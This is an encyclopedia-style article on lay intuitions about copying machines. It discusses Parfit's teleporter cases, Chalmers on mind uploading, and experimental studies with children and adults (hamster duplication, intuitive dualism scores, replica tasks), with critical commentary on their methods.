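# Folk intuitions about duplication, teleportation and mind uploading

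## Three imagined machines and four questions about them

Folk intuitions about duplication, teleportation and mind uploading are the judgements that people without philosophical training make about imaginary machines that copy a person. Psychologists and experimental philosophers (philosophers who test claims about intuition by running studies) describe such a machine to adults, or stage one for children, and ask what happened to whoever went in. Much of the interest comes from the hypothesis that people are intuitive dualists, who think of the mind as separate from the body whatever they would say if asked about brains. If people think that a copied body lacks the original's mind, that looks like evidence for the hypothesis, but its strength depends on which machine the researchers described and which question they asked.

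### The machines

Suppose a woman called Ruth steps into a scanner. She has a scar on her knee, she is afraid of dogs, and she remembers the smell of her grandmother's kitchen. The scanner records the state of every cell in her body. What happens next depends on what the scanner is connected to.

A duplicator leaves Ruth, the original, where she is and builds a second woman, the duplicate, out of new matter. A teleporter takes Ruth apart, and a matching woman appears somewhere else. It may build her from new matter (recreation), or it may send Ruth's own atoms and put them back together (reassembly). A mind uploader copies the structure of Ruth's brain into a computer, which then runs it. The result, an upload, has no new body.

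The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three forms of uploading. In the destructive form, technicians freeze a brain and record it layer by layer. The nondestructive form leaves the brain intact, but would need a brain scanner far finer than any expected soon. In the gradual form, tiny devices each learn to behave like one neuron and then replace it, until no neurons remain.

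An upload of Ruth also has to do more than behave like her. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either draw on the trace of the memory or report that there was none.

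Real emulation is a long way from Ruth. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, though as Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, had to remind an excited public that month, nobody has uploaded a fly. Scientists also have the full wiring of a one-millimetre worm and have still not managed to emulate its brain activity, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

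### Parfit's two journeys

The most famous teleporter appears in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The narrator presses a green button on Earth, and a scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of all his cells. The record reaches Mars by radio three minutes later, and a machine there builds a matching body out of new matter. The narrator loses consciousness and seems to wake a moment later, still with the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Parfit calls this Simple Teletransportation. He says that some readers of science fiction consider it the fastest way to travel, while others think that the man who presses the button dies and that someone else, exactly like him, walks out on Mars.

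Several years and many trips later, the narrator presses the button and nothing seems to happen. The attendant explains that a new scanner records the traveller without destroying him, so the narrator can now talk over an intercom to himself on Mars. A man in a white coat then tells him that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. His healthy Replica tries to console him, saying that he loves the narrator's wife, will help to bring up the children and will finish the book the narrator is writing. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. He thinks it clear in this case that the Replica is another person, since "when I pinch myself, he feels nothing."

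In the terms used above, Simple Teletransportation is recreation, and the Branch-Line Case is duplication over a long distance. The copying is equally accurate in both. The only difference for the man on Mars is that his predecessor is still alive and can talk to him, yet this makes it much harder to believe that the process is a way of travelling.

Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. David Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 12*, writes that on this view the traveller should hear of his coming death with relative indifference. This is a claim about what people ought to care about. Parfit knows it conflicts with what most people believe, and he says in advance that he will argue that some of those beliefs are false.

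### The four questions

"Is it still her?" can mean several things. Studies of copies have covered at least four, called retention, identity, consciousness and approval below.

**Retention** is the extent to which the copy has the original's properties. For example, does the duplicate have Ruth's scar, her fear of dogs and her memory of the kitchen? Mental continuity is the retention of memories, beliefs, feelings and character. Parfit gives a stricter account of a closely related idea, psychological continuity. He counts direct connections, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. A person today and a person yesterday are strongly connected if the number of direct connections between them is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. These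 chains can link Ruth at sixty to Ruth at forty even if she remembers nothing of a particular day when she was forty, because on every day in between she remembered a good deal of the day before.

The word "remember" can be misleading here. Parfit points out that, in the ordinary sense, Ruth remembers an experience only if she seems to remember it, she really had it, and the apparent memory depends on it in the normal way. A duplicate built this morning has never been in a kitchen, so someone could be quite sure that the smell is as vivid in the duplicate's mind as in Ruth's and still say that the duplicate does not remember it. That "no" would be a judgement about the duplicate's history and would leave open what her mind contains.

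**Identity** is the question of whether the copy is Ruth. Parfit uses the example of two white billiard balls, which may be qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. If he paints one red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its former self, but it is still numerically the same ball. Everyday English uses "the same" for both relations. When people say that a man is "not the same person" since his accident, they mean that he has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes that this remark presupposes that he still exists. Survey respondents who are asked whether the copy is "the same person" may therefore answer whether it resembles Ruth.

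**Consciousness** here means phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences that feel like something to whoever has them. Chalmers treats "will the upload be conscious?" and "will it be me?" as separate questions and thinks both are among the hardest in philosophy.

**Approval** is the question of whether anyone should make the copy, or use the machine, in the first place.

A person can combine the answers in almost any way without contradiction. Ruth's sister might accept that the duplicate has all of Ruth's memories but deny that she is Ruth, because the original Ruth is standing next to the duplicate. She might think that a botched reassembly had wiped Ruth's memory but that the person who came out was still Ruth. She might believe that an upload stores everything Ruth knew but feels nothing, or that a duplicate with no memories would still feel pain. Approval doesn't have to follow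 from the other answers either. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the neuroscientists whose opinions the McGovern Institute collected, accepts that a detailed enough simulation of a human brain could in theory be conscious, but sees little reason to want one. Someone else might think an upload is an unfeeling record of Ruth and still welcome it as a memorial.

The answers to some of these questions depend on each other. Chalmers observes that if an upload is not conscious, one may well conclude that it is not a person, and so not Ruth. People who think identity depends on mental continuity will not call a copy Ruth if they think it lacks her memories. A single doubt can therefore produce several negative answers, and a researcher who has asked only one question cannot tell which doubt led to a negative answer.

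### What the main theories imply

Substance dualists hold that the mind is a non-physical thing distinct from the body. Plato and Descartes both thought of people as souls of this sort. Dualists can disagree about whether the duplicate would have a mind, even though the scan contains only physical facts about Ruth. Parfit notes that mental events could all be non-physical and still depend causally on events in a brain. A dualist who accepts this can expect the duplicate to wake with a mind of her own and apparent memories of the kitchen. Another dualist might think that a mind belongs permanently to one body, and expect the duplicate to have no mind. Dualists also have to say whether Ruth's soul travels when she uses the teleporter, and whether a soul can attach to a computer after an upload. Dualism by itself settles none of these questions, so a person's verdict about a copy doesn't by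 itself show whether they are a dualist.

Physicalists hold that mental life is wholly physical, so an exact physical copy has the same kind of mental life. This answers two of the questions for the duplicator and for a teleporter that works perfectly. The copy has Ruth's mental states, allowing for the quibble about "remember", and she is conscious. Whether she is Ruth remains open, and Parfit says physicalists may go either way. Some accept what he calls the Physical Criterion, on which Ruth lasts only as long as enough of her brain does, so they count recreation as death. Reassembly is harder to judge, and Parfit compares it to a gold watch that spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf and then goes back on its owner's wrist. Other physicalists accept the Psychological Criterion, on which mental continuity with the right kind of cause is enough. On this view, the woman on Mars is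 Ruth if any reliable cause will do, but not if it must be the normal cause, which involves the continued existence of the same brain.

Parfit adds to both criteria the condition that the continuity must not branch, which rules out counting Ruth and her duplicate as one person. Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, so they would say that Ruth is the woman still in the scanner.

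Physicalism does not settle whether an upload has a mental life, because a computer is not a physical copy of a brain. The dispute is over whether the substrate, the material in which a mind is realised, matters. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system works, whatever it is made of, so an upload organised in the right way can be conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living systems can be conscious.

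Chalmers sides with the functionalists, and his main argument uses gradual uploading. In it, the devices replace Ruth's neurons one at a time, each behaving exactly as the cell before it did. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps insisting that she is conscious. If her consciousness is gone by the end, it either vanished at a single step or faded over many. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end all her experience. If it faded, there was a period when her experience was badly degraded, perhaps down to black and white, while she sincerely reported that nothing was different. Chalmers finds that implausible too and concludes that she stays conscious throughout. A biological theorist can reply that Ruth's behaviour is stipulated to stay the same, so she would give the same reports whether or not her experience faded. Chalmers concedes that fading remains logically possible.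 The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce what each neuron does, which would be false if some of the brain's workings were not computable.

Accepting functionalism does not settle the question of identity. If Ruth had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same organisation and the same kind of experience, but killing Ruth would still kill her. Chalmers uses such a twin to show that having the same organisation is not enough to be the same person, and he admits that he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He also thinks that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure would not tell anyone everything about its experience. This idea draws many people towards dualism, but Chalmers still accepts that computers could be conscious.

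Psychological essentialism is the tendency to suppose that a thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is. It describes how people think and makes no claim about what minds are. Someone who thinks this way about Ruth may feel that the duplicate has all of her features but lacks what made her Ruth. The same person might feel that way about a perfect copy of a wedding ring without believing that rings have souls. Essentialism therefore predicts that people will be reluctant to call the duplicate Ruth. It leaves open whether a computer could hold the inner nature and whether that nature travels with the original matter. If it does, Ruth would survive reassembly but not recreation. Essentialism also implies little about consciousness, because the duplicate could have an inner nature and a mental life of her own.

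### Why anyone asks laypeople

A poll cannot settle what happens to Ruth. Critics of science-fiction cases also doubt that anyone's reactions to them are worth much. Parfit quotes W. V. Quine's worry that philosophers who use such cases treat words as having more meaning than our past needs gave them. Parfit replies that the cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves rather than our words. He writes that through the cases "we discover what we believe to be involved in our own continued existence."

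The important word there is "we". Sara Weaver and John Turri discuss it in the introduction to *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, which reports their own experiments. They describe the objection that someone who wants to know what makes a wolf a wolf should ask a biologist, and it is not obvious why persons should be different. Some philosophers answer that they are studying the concept of a person that people already have, and Parfit himself wrote of "the criteria of personal identity that we actually use". But a claim about the concept people have is a claim about human psychology, and a philosopher who makes it without studying other people is relying on a sample of one, or at best of a few colleagues who have read the same books. If an argument starts from what everybody would say about the Branch-Line Case, somebody ought to ask people about the case.

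Psychologists use copying machines for a different reason, to study belief in dualism indirectly. People asked about it directly may never have heard of dualism, and those who have may give the answer they learned at school, that the mind is what the brain does. The developmental psychologist Bruce Hood wrote in HuffPost that many people feel an identical copy could not have all of their thoughts, feelings and memories, even if terms like dualism mean nothing to them. He wanted to know when that feeling begins. Because young children are poor at verbal thought experiments, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed them a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster, in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*

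Because this approach is indirect, when a child or an adult says that the copy lacks a memory, the researcher has to infer the belief behind the answer. The person might believe in dualism or essentialism, might be using "remember" in its strict sense, or might simply doubt that the machine copies brains well.

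## Whether a copied body is thought to have the original's mind

Before their work with hamsters, Hood and Bloom pretended to copy blankets and teddy bears. Many young children love one such object and refuse any substitute. The two psychologists wanted to know whether these children love the object's look and feel, which a copy would share, or that particular object. Their duplicating machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice slipped the replicas in from behind a screen, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*.

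Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, found that children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object than for a favourite toy. A quarter of the children would not let a machine copy the object they took to bed every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. A second study used something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. Many children thought it was worth more than its exact duplicate, though they showed no such preference for the original when the experimenters copied a different sort of valuable object.

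Wanting an original object over a copy need not involve dualism, since children are unlikely to think that one of the Queen's belongings has a mind. Hood (2012), in *Essentialism*, attributes such attachments to psychological essentialism. He adds that this work led him and his colleagues to ask whether a child would expect a machine that copies objects to copy minds too.

### A hamster with a blue heart

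Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom first had to convince five- and six-year-olds that a machine could copy objects. The machine had two metal boxes covered in dials, lights and switches. An experimenter showed the children that both boxes were empty, put a toy in the first, shut the door and switched the machine on. A few seconds later the second box buzzed, and the experimenter opened both to reveal two matching toys. The children volunteered that the machine had copied the toy. Hood said in an interview (You Are Not So Smart, *Transcript*) that the children called the two toys "absolutely identical" when the experimenters asked whether they were the same.

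After several of these demonstrations, the children met a live hamster. The experimenters told each child that the hamster had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. Then, to give the hamster something to remember, they whispered the child's name in its ear, showed it a picture the child had just drawn, and asked the child to tickle it. The hamster went into the first box, the machine buzzed, and the doors opened to reveal two hamsters, which were in fact littermates.

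The experimenters then asked, for each hamster in turn, whether it had the marble, the blue heart and the broken tooth, and whether it remembered the child's name, the picture and the tickling. The children could not answer by looking, because neither a memory nor a blue heart is visible from outside. In the first of their five studies, Hood and colleagues found that children thought the duplicate had more of the physical properties than of the memories.

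Most of the children believed that the two hamsters shared physical traits, but about half doubted that they shared memories, according to Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early*. Hood wrote in HuffPost that in all five studies about a third of the children thought the machine had failed and that the second hamster had none of the first one's properties. You Are Not So Smart's *The Self Illusion* (2012), which predates the paper, reports that one third of the children thought the machine had copied everything, one third thought it had copied nothing, and one third thought it had copied only the physical properties.

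These figures agree if "about half" means half of the children who thought the body had been copied. Two-thirds of the children thought so, and half of them would be the one-third who said that only the body was copied. If "about half" means half of all the children, the accounts differ somewhat. Under either reading, no clear majority separated the hamster's mind from its body. The published finding is a difference between averages, and a minority of the children may account for most of that difference.

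The children who thought that nothing had been copied had just watched the same machine produce identical toys, so they were treating hamsters differently from toys. They may have believed that living things are special, or just suspected that a hamster was too hard for the machine to copy, and neither explanation requires them to have thought of the mind as separate from the body.

### Cameras and names

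One objection is that the children were right about the second hamster, since as far as they knew it had just come into existence and nobody had ever tickled it. Hood answers this with the second study, which put a digital camera through the machine. The camera had blue batteries, corresponding to the blue heart, and stored photographs, corresponding to the memories. The second camera had never taken a picture, but most children assumed that it would contain the photographs. Children thought the hamster's memories were less likely to be duplicated than the events recorded by the camera. Evidently most of them accepted that a new object can hold a record of something that happened before it existed.

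The comparison isn't quite exact, though, because the photographs and the marble only have to be there now, while the second hamster can remember being tickled, in the strict sense, only if it was tickled. A child who used "remember" that way could say yes to the photographs and the marble and no to the tickling without having any view about what minds are. Five-year-olds may not be so strict, but asking whether the second hamster would flinch when the child's hand came near would have avoided the problem.

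Hood and colleagues report that their third and fourth studies ruled out simpler explanations that don't involve beliefs about minds. In the fifth, they gave the original hamster a name, and the children became even less inclined to think that its memories had been copied. According to Scientific American, about 70 per cent of children doubted that the memories had been copied when the hamster had a name, compared with about half when it didn't.

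Calling the hamster Dax doesn't affect its brain or what a machine can do, so the name should have made no difference if the children had been reasoning only about whether a machine can copy memories. Hood suspects the name leads children to see the hamster as more human and more unique. That would make this result more like the one about blankets, where children wanted a particular blanket.

In discussing the hamster studies, Hood links memory to individuality and mentions the philosopher John Locke, who argued that personal identity depends on what a person remembers. If children have a rough version of Locke's idea, and think that Dax's memories are part of what makes him Dax, then for them, asking whether the second hamster has Dax's memories comes close to asking whether it is Dax. They would say no, because they can see Dax in the other box. Some of the children may therefore have answered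 a question about identity when the experimenters meant to ask whether the second hamster retained the memories.

### Adults and a perfect scanner

Adults know more about brains than five-year-olds do, and they can follow a thought experiment without a magic trick to illustrate it. In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) turned the hamster demonstration into a written story and gave it to 98 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

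The story is set in a future where scientists have a duplicating device. A computer records every molecule and atom of an object in one chamber, and the device uses this record to build a copy in a second chamber from basic chemical elements. The text describes a "100% identical copy" and "a 100% success rate", and a picture shows how the device works. Forstmann and Burgmer stressed these figures so that participants would not question the machine's accuracy. After some successful trials with solid objects, the scientists put in Jimmy, the lab hamster. One second later a perfect duplicate appears, named Bert in the story.

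Participants learned twelve facts about Jimmy. Six were physical, including a limp, a dark spot in his fur, a scar on his back, a current case of flu, and one fact each about his brain and his eye. The other six were mental, such as that he is afraid of the cruel lab intern, feels at home in the lab, reacts when someone calls his name and vividly remembers his sister. The mental facts covered a broader range than those in the children's version, since only some of them were memories.

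Participants rated whether each fact applied to Jimmy after the copying and whether it applied to Bert. The scale had seven points, from "definitely no" through "undecided" to "definitely yes". Forstmann and Burgmer averaged the six physical ratings and the six mental ratings separately for each hamster. They asked about Jimmy as well as Bert because some people might think the scan had changed Jimmy too. If so, a low rating for Bert might have nothing to do with his being a copy.

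Jimmy's physical and mental averages were both about 6.7, so participants thought the scan had left him much as he was. Bert's physical average was 5.77 and his mental average was 3.91.

Forstmann and Burgmer also checked which of Bert's ratings rose and fell together, and found that the mental ratings formed one group and the physical ratings another. The rating about his brain belonged more with the scar and the limp than with the fear and the memories, so participants apparently treated the state of his brain as a fact about his body. The six mental ratings were highly consistent with one another, so a participant who doubted that Bert remembered the sister also tended to doubt that he feared the intern. This makes it unlikely that reluctance to apply the word "remember" produced the whole result.

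### Working out the score

Forstmann and Burgmer combine the four averages into what they call an intuitive dualism score. It takes the drop in mental ratings from original to duplicate and subtracts the drop in physical ratings:

Score = (original's mental rating − duplicate's mental rating) − (original's physical rating − duplicate's physical rating)

Suppose a participant gives Jimmy 7 for both body and mind, and gives Bert 6 for body and 4 for mind. The mind rating drops by 3 and the body rating by 1, so the score is the difference, 2. Someone who thought the machine was unreliable in every respect might give Bert 4 for both, and would score 0. A participant who was certain that the machine had copied the body perfectly but none of the mental facts would score 6.

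In Study 1a, the mental drop was 2.85 and the physical drop was 0.93, a difference of 1.92. The other rows of this table show the difference, calculated the same way, for Studies 1b and 1c, which changed the story in ways explained below.

| Study and subject | Participants | Mental drop | Physical drop | Score | Duplicate's mental rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, hamsters with names | 98 | 2.85 | 0.93 | 1.92 | 3.91 |
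| 1b, hamsters without names | 58 | 2.09 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 4.45 |
| 1c, human scientist | 67 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 4.92 |
| 1c, robot | 55 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 5.94 |

For the robot, "mental" stands for computational properties, such as what its programming lets it do.

Participants rated Bert's body almost a whole point lower than the original's, even though the text had guaranteed a perfect copy. Only about 30 per cent gave the two hamsters the same physical rating. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that some participants distrusted the machine, or thought that a physical fact such as the limp might have a partly psychological cause. Some may also have thought of a scar as the mark of an old wound and reasoned that Bert had never been wounded.

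Distrust of the machine would be a serious problem for the score. Subtracting the physical drop corrects for it only if participants expect a small copying error to damage a mind and a body equally, and they might not. Someone who believes that the mind is entirely physical could easily imagine that a few thousand misplaced molecules would scramble a memory but make no difference to a scar. That person would get a high score.

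Forstmann and Burgmer dealt with this by looking separately at the 29 participants who rated the two hamsters' bodies equally. Their physical drop was zero, so their score was simply their mental drop, which was 1.15 and statistically significant. The result also held among the participants, about a quarter of the sample, who gave both bodies the maximum rating of 7.

This is good evidence that doubts about the machine, at least the ones participants expressed, do not fully explain the drop. But the smaller group's average of 1.15 is well below the full sample's 1.92, so some of the full sample's drop may have come from people who did not accept that the copy was perfect. The smaller group's mental drops also had a standard deviation of 1.78, larger than their average, which suggests that many participants saw little or no drop and a few saw a very large one. And someone who believes the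 machine can copy a scar and a dark patch of fur may still doubt that it can copy every connection in a brain, which only one of the six physical facts touched on.

### What the names added

In Study 1b, 58 new participants read the same story, with the names Jimmy and Bert replaced by "the original hamster" and "the duplicate hamster". Forstmann and Burgmer were worried that the different names had encouraged people to think of two individuals with minds of their own, since naming had strengthened the effect in children.

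The score fell by 0.84, to 1.08. Forstmann and Burgmer describe the effect as unrelated to naming. The effect certainly did not depend on names, but its size may have. Their published tests imply a standard error (the typical error in a sample's average) of about 0.18 for the first score and 0.25 for the second. The drop is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the two samples were separate, and people were not randomly assigned to the stories, so the names may not be the only reason for the drop.

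The duplicate's mental rating rose from 3.91 to 4.45, while his physical rating hardly moved, from 5.77 to 5.63. The wording may have contributed to the rise. One of the facts in Study 1a was that Jimmy reacts when his name is called, and it isn't obvious whether the equivalent for Bert is reacting to "Jimmy", the name the original learned, or to "Bert", which he has never heard.

Forstmann and Burgmer acknowledge that even without names, readers can tell from the words "original" and "duplicate" that there are two hamsters. They later removed the second hamster by having the machine teleport Jimmy.

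### A scientist and a robot

In Study 1c the machine copied either an unnamed human scientist or an unnamed robot, and Forstmann and Burgmer adapted the twelve facts to each. Where the hamster had learned to run a complex maze in under ten seconds, the scientist could solve a Rubik's Cube in under a minute, and the robot had been programmed to solve a hard mathematical puzzle in under ten milliseconds. In a pretest with 80 other people, 95 per cent of those who read about the scientist thought he had a mind, compared with 23 per cent of those who read about the robot.

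The robot lost about as much of its body (0.38) as of its computing (0.39), so its score, the difference between the two, was almost zero. The scientist's score was 0.57. Forstmann and Burgmer randomly assigned participants to the two stories, so this comparison is much safer than those between studies, and a difference this large would rarely occur by chance. It shows that participants were not simply rating duplicates lower on the less bodily questions.

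The robot, however, has the same weakness as the children's camera. Both have a digital memory in place of a mind, and people copy digital memories every day. Someone who believes the mind is separate from the body would expect the robot's programs to survive copying better than the scientist's thoughts, and so would someone who thinks the brain is physical but much harder to copy than a hard disk. A fairer control would be something mindless but as intricate and unfamiliar as a brain, though it is hard to think of one.

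The scientist has the smallest score of the three subjects that people credit with minds. This is surprising if the score measures belief in something like a soul, since people are surely at least as ready to attribute souls to humans as to hamsters. The scores again come from separate samples. Because Study 1c left out the names, the proper comparison is with the unnamed hamster's 1.08, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. The studies therefore do not establish that people are less dualist about humans than about hamsters, but they give no support to the idea that people are more dualist about humans.

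The scientist's score is also hard to interpret because of an odd result for the original. Participants rated the original hamsters about equally on body and mind, but they gave the original scientist 6.74 for his physical properties and only 5.98 for his mental ones, as though being scanned had changed his mind while leaving his body unchanged. Forstmann and Burgmer were not sure why, but they suggested that a human, unlike a hamster, would understand what was happening and what it implied, and that this might affect him.

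Participants may instead have thought that the scientist's mind had not changed at all. Nobody rated him before the scan, so his average mental rating of 5.98 may reflect doubts people had about some of the mental statements from the start. His six mental ratings were much less consistent with one another than the original hamster's, which could be because one or two awkward statements lowered the average.

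The original scientist already had a gap of 0.76 between his physical and mental ratings, which had a large effect on his score because the score subtracts it from the duplicate's gap. The duplicate scientist's physical rating was 6.26 and his mental rating was 4.92, a gap of 1.34. The gap for the unnamed duplicate hamster was 1.18. If Forstmann and Burgmer had asked only about duplicates, participants would have appeared to separate mind from body slightly more for the scientist than for the unnamed hamster. After the subtraction, the scientist's score is lower than the hamster's.

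The subtraction is reasonable if the gap came from awkward statements, since these would affect the ratings of both men equally. It is less clearly reasonable if participants really thought the experience had unsettled the original, because the duplicate has had the worse shock of discovering that he is a copy. Part of the further drop in his mental ratings could then be a sensible guess about how a person would react to such news. The hamster results can't be explained in a similar way.

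Forstmann and Burgmer used hamsters again in their remaining five studies, which also tested the effects of distraction and intuitive thinking. They thought the hamster showed the effect more clearly, and they worried that religious ideas about immortal souls might influence answers about a human being. Seven of the eight studies in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists* are therefore about a hamster's mind.

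### How much of a mind the duplicate gets

Later researchers sometimes describe such findings more strongly than the ratings allow. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, for instance, reports in its introduction that people say a replica would keep physical characteristics such as a scar "but not one's knowledge and beliefs." But Forstmann and Burgmer's participants did not, on average, deny the duplicate a mind like the original's. Bert's mental rating of 3.91 was close to the scale's midpoint of 4, labelled "undecided", and the ratings for the unnamed duplicate hamster (4.45) and the duplicate scientist (4.92) were on the "yes" side.

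Bert's mental ratings averaged near the middle of the seven-point scale, but their standard deviation was 1.88, which is wide for such a scale, so many participants must have been well away from "undecided". Some probably thought Bert had none of Jimmy's mental life. Others must have thought he had most or all of it, or the average would have been far lower.

A low rating may reflect uncertainty rather than a belief that some of the mind was missing. Forstmann and Burgmer speak of "retention", which sounds like a quantity, but a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" measures how sure someone is. A participant who gave a 4 to the statement about the sister may have imagined a hamster with a faded memory of her, or may have thought the memory was either fully there or completely absent, without knowing which.

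## Whether the lower mental ratings show belief in a separate mind

Participants were surer that Bert, the copied hamster, had Jimmy's limp than that he remembered Jimmy's sister. Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that adults are intuitive dualists. The inference has three premises:

1. The duplicate is an exact physical copy of the original.
2. People still doubt that the duplicate has the original's mental states.
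3. Anyone who thought that a creature's physical state settles its mental state would have no such doubt.

If all three hold, people do not think that physical states settle mental ones.

The first premise is true in the story, but participants also have to believe it. If they don't, their doubts may only be about the machine. The second premise treats a low rating as doubt about what is in Bert's mind, but a participant may have been thinking about whether Bert is Jimmy. The third premise is about how a physicalist would answer, and it looks wrong for at least one of the six mental facts.

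The conclusion also leaves open what kind of dualists people are. Forstmann and Burgmer set aside property dualism, the view that mental properties arise from brain activity but can't be reduced to it, because a property dualist would expect a copied brain to produce the same mind. They don't think their participants agree with Descartes either. In a later study, participants cared whether the hamster's original atoms went into the new body, so Forstmann and Burgmer call them "essentialistic dualists", people who think of the mind as a non-physical essence tied to particular matter. Hodge (2008) had already challenged the claim that all humans are intuitively Cartesian substance dualists.

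### Doubts about the machine

The drop in mental ratings persisted among people who rated the two bodies equally, and Forstmann and Burgmer report that it remained when they adjusted statistically for the drop in physical ratings. Neither check rules out the possibility that some participants thought the machine miscopies only brains.

Forstmann and Burgmer mention a variation that might help, in which a witch duplicates the hamster by willpower alone. They suspect that the gap between the physical and mental ratings could shrink or even reverse. A reversal would be hard to explain by the complexity of brains, because a witch who can copy a memory should find it easy to copy a scar. It would better fit the idea that people expect physical methods to copy bodies and magical ones to copy minds.

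### The hamster's sister

One of the six mental facts about Jimmy is that he vividly remembers his sister. Suppose a participant, Nadia, is a thoroughgoing physicalist who accepts that Bert's brain matches Jimmy's atom for atom. She expects that if Jimmy's sister were put in Bert's cage, Bert would greet her just as Jimmy would, with the same picture of her in his head. She then has to answer whether Bert vividly remembers his sister.

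Bert came out of a machine one second ago, so he has never met this hamster and arguably has no sister. Nadia uses "remember" in its strict sense, so she answers "definitely no", which scores 1. She answers this way because the two hamsters never met, which is a physical fact about the past, and not because she believes in a non-physical mind. Nadia thinks that the physical facts settle everything, and she counts the facts about last month as well as the facts about Bert's atoms today. Similarly, a perfect copy of a signed novel has the same ink in the same places, but the author never signed it.

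If Nadia gives Jimmy 7 for everything, and gives Bert 7 for everything except a 1 for the statement about the sister, Bert's physical average is 7 and his mental average is (5 × 7 + 1) / 6 = 6. Her intuitive dualism score is therefore 1, not far below the 1.15 of the people who rated the two bodies equally. If she also decides that "Jimmy" isn't Bert's name, and gives another 1 to the statement about reacting to his name, his mental average falls to (4 × 7 + 2) / 6 = 5. Her score is then 2, slightly above the full sample's 1.92, so she looks like a typical intuitive dualist even though she is a committed physicalist.

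The best reply is that the six mental ratings were consistent, whereas Nadia's would not be, since she would doubt the memory but give Bert a 7 for being afraid of the lab intern. But that consistency was calculated from all 98 participants, including some who must have thought Bert had most of Jimmy's mind and others who thought he had very little of it. A few people like Nadia would hardly have changed the result. They would have mattered much more among the 29 people who rated the bodies equally, who provide the best evidence against distrust of the machine.

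A looser version of Nadia's thought could also have lowered all six ratings together. People might reason that Bert has only just arrived, so he can't feel at home in the lab or have learned to fear the intern. Anyone who reasons this way has forgotten that a copied brain would already have Jimmy's habits and fears. People could make this mistake about copying whatever they believe about minds.

### One hamster or two

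Participants answered the same twelve questions about Jimmy and then about Bert, which they may have taken as a hint that the answers should differ. They also know that two animals can look alike, as twins do, and still have separate mental lives. Someone who thinks Bert is a different hamster may give him lower mental ratings for that reason alone.

Forstmann and Burgmer answered this in Study 4a by removing the second hamster. In the new story, the machine destroys Jimmy's body as it scans him, and the questions concern only the hamster that appears in the second chamber. Eighty people gave this hamster an average rating of 6.14 for his physical properties and 5.17 for his mental ones. The gap of 0.97 shows that people can doubt the mental states even when there is only one hamster.

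But it is only about half the 1.86 gap between Bert's two ratings in Study 1a. The samples were separate, so the comparison is rough, but the presence of a second individual may explain a good part of the original result. A quarter of the participants in Study 4a gave the teleported hamster the highest rating on every item, as a physicalist should. The new story also doesn't entirely remove the second individual, because a participant who thinks the machine killed Jimmy and built a replacement still has two hamsters in mind, one after the other.

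### Replicas and the afterlife

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, uses a task that largely avoids the problem of the sister. In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, she asked 240 people to suppose it was possible to grow a replica of an adult donor's body, preserving every aspect of the body and brain. They then said whether psychological traits would emerge in the replica. Half of the 80 traits were thoughts, such as having a concept of a person or forming sentences, and the rest were actions and emotions, such as walking and anger.

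People can have a concept of a person without having met a particular individual, so a strict reading of "remember" cannot explain the answers. Participants still rated thoughts as less likely to emerge than actions and emotions. Berent's explanation is that people readily connect walking with legs and anger with a face, but have no body part to connect with a concept.

The words "grow" and "emerge" may also have made people imagine something like a clone, which starts life without having learned anything. In another experiment in the same paper, people judged that actions and emotions are inborn and that knowledge and beliefs are not. Someone with those views who pictured a newly grown body would expect it to get angry and to walk, but not to know much. Berent can reply that participants were told the brain is preserved. She also thinks dualism makes people deny that knowledge is inborn.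 Still, a task that described a finished adult copy would be easier to interpret.

#### The autism comparison

Berent builds on a theory by the psychologist Paul Bloom. Even infants expect an object to move only when something touches it. People also have a theory of mind, the ability to explain what others do by their beliefs and desires. When a thirsty woman reaches for a bottle, her hand moves although nothing has pushed it. Bloom suggests that people resolve this conflict by treating her thirst and beliefs as non-physical causes. If so, people with a weaker theory of mind should be less dualist.

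Berent and two colleagues tested this by comparing autistic and non-autistic people. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* reports that the autistic participants were more likely to think that thoughts would transfer to a replica. In a second experiment, only the non-autistic participants thought that a person's thoughts would persist in the afterlife. A general tendency to say "yes" would not explain both results, because it would have raised the autistic participants' answers in both tasks. According to the study's abstract, reprinted on Bownds's blog in *Autism attenuates the perception of the mind-body divide* (2022), non-autistic people who had more difficulty with theory of mind also tended to give more physicalist answers.

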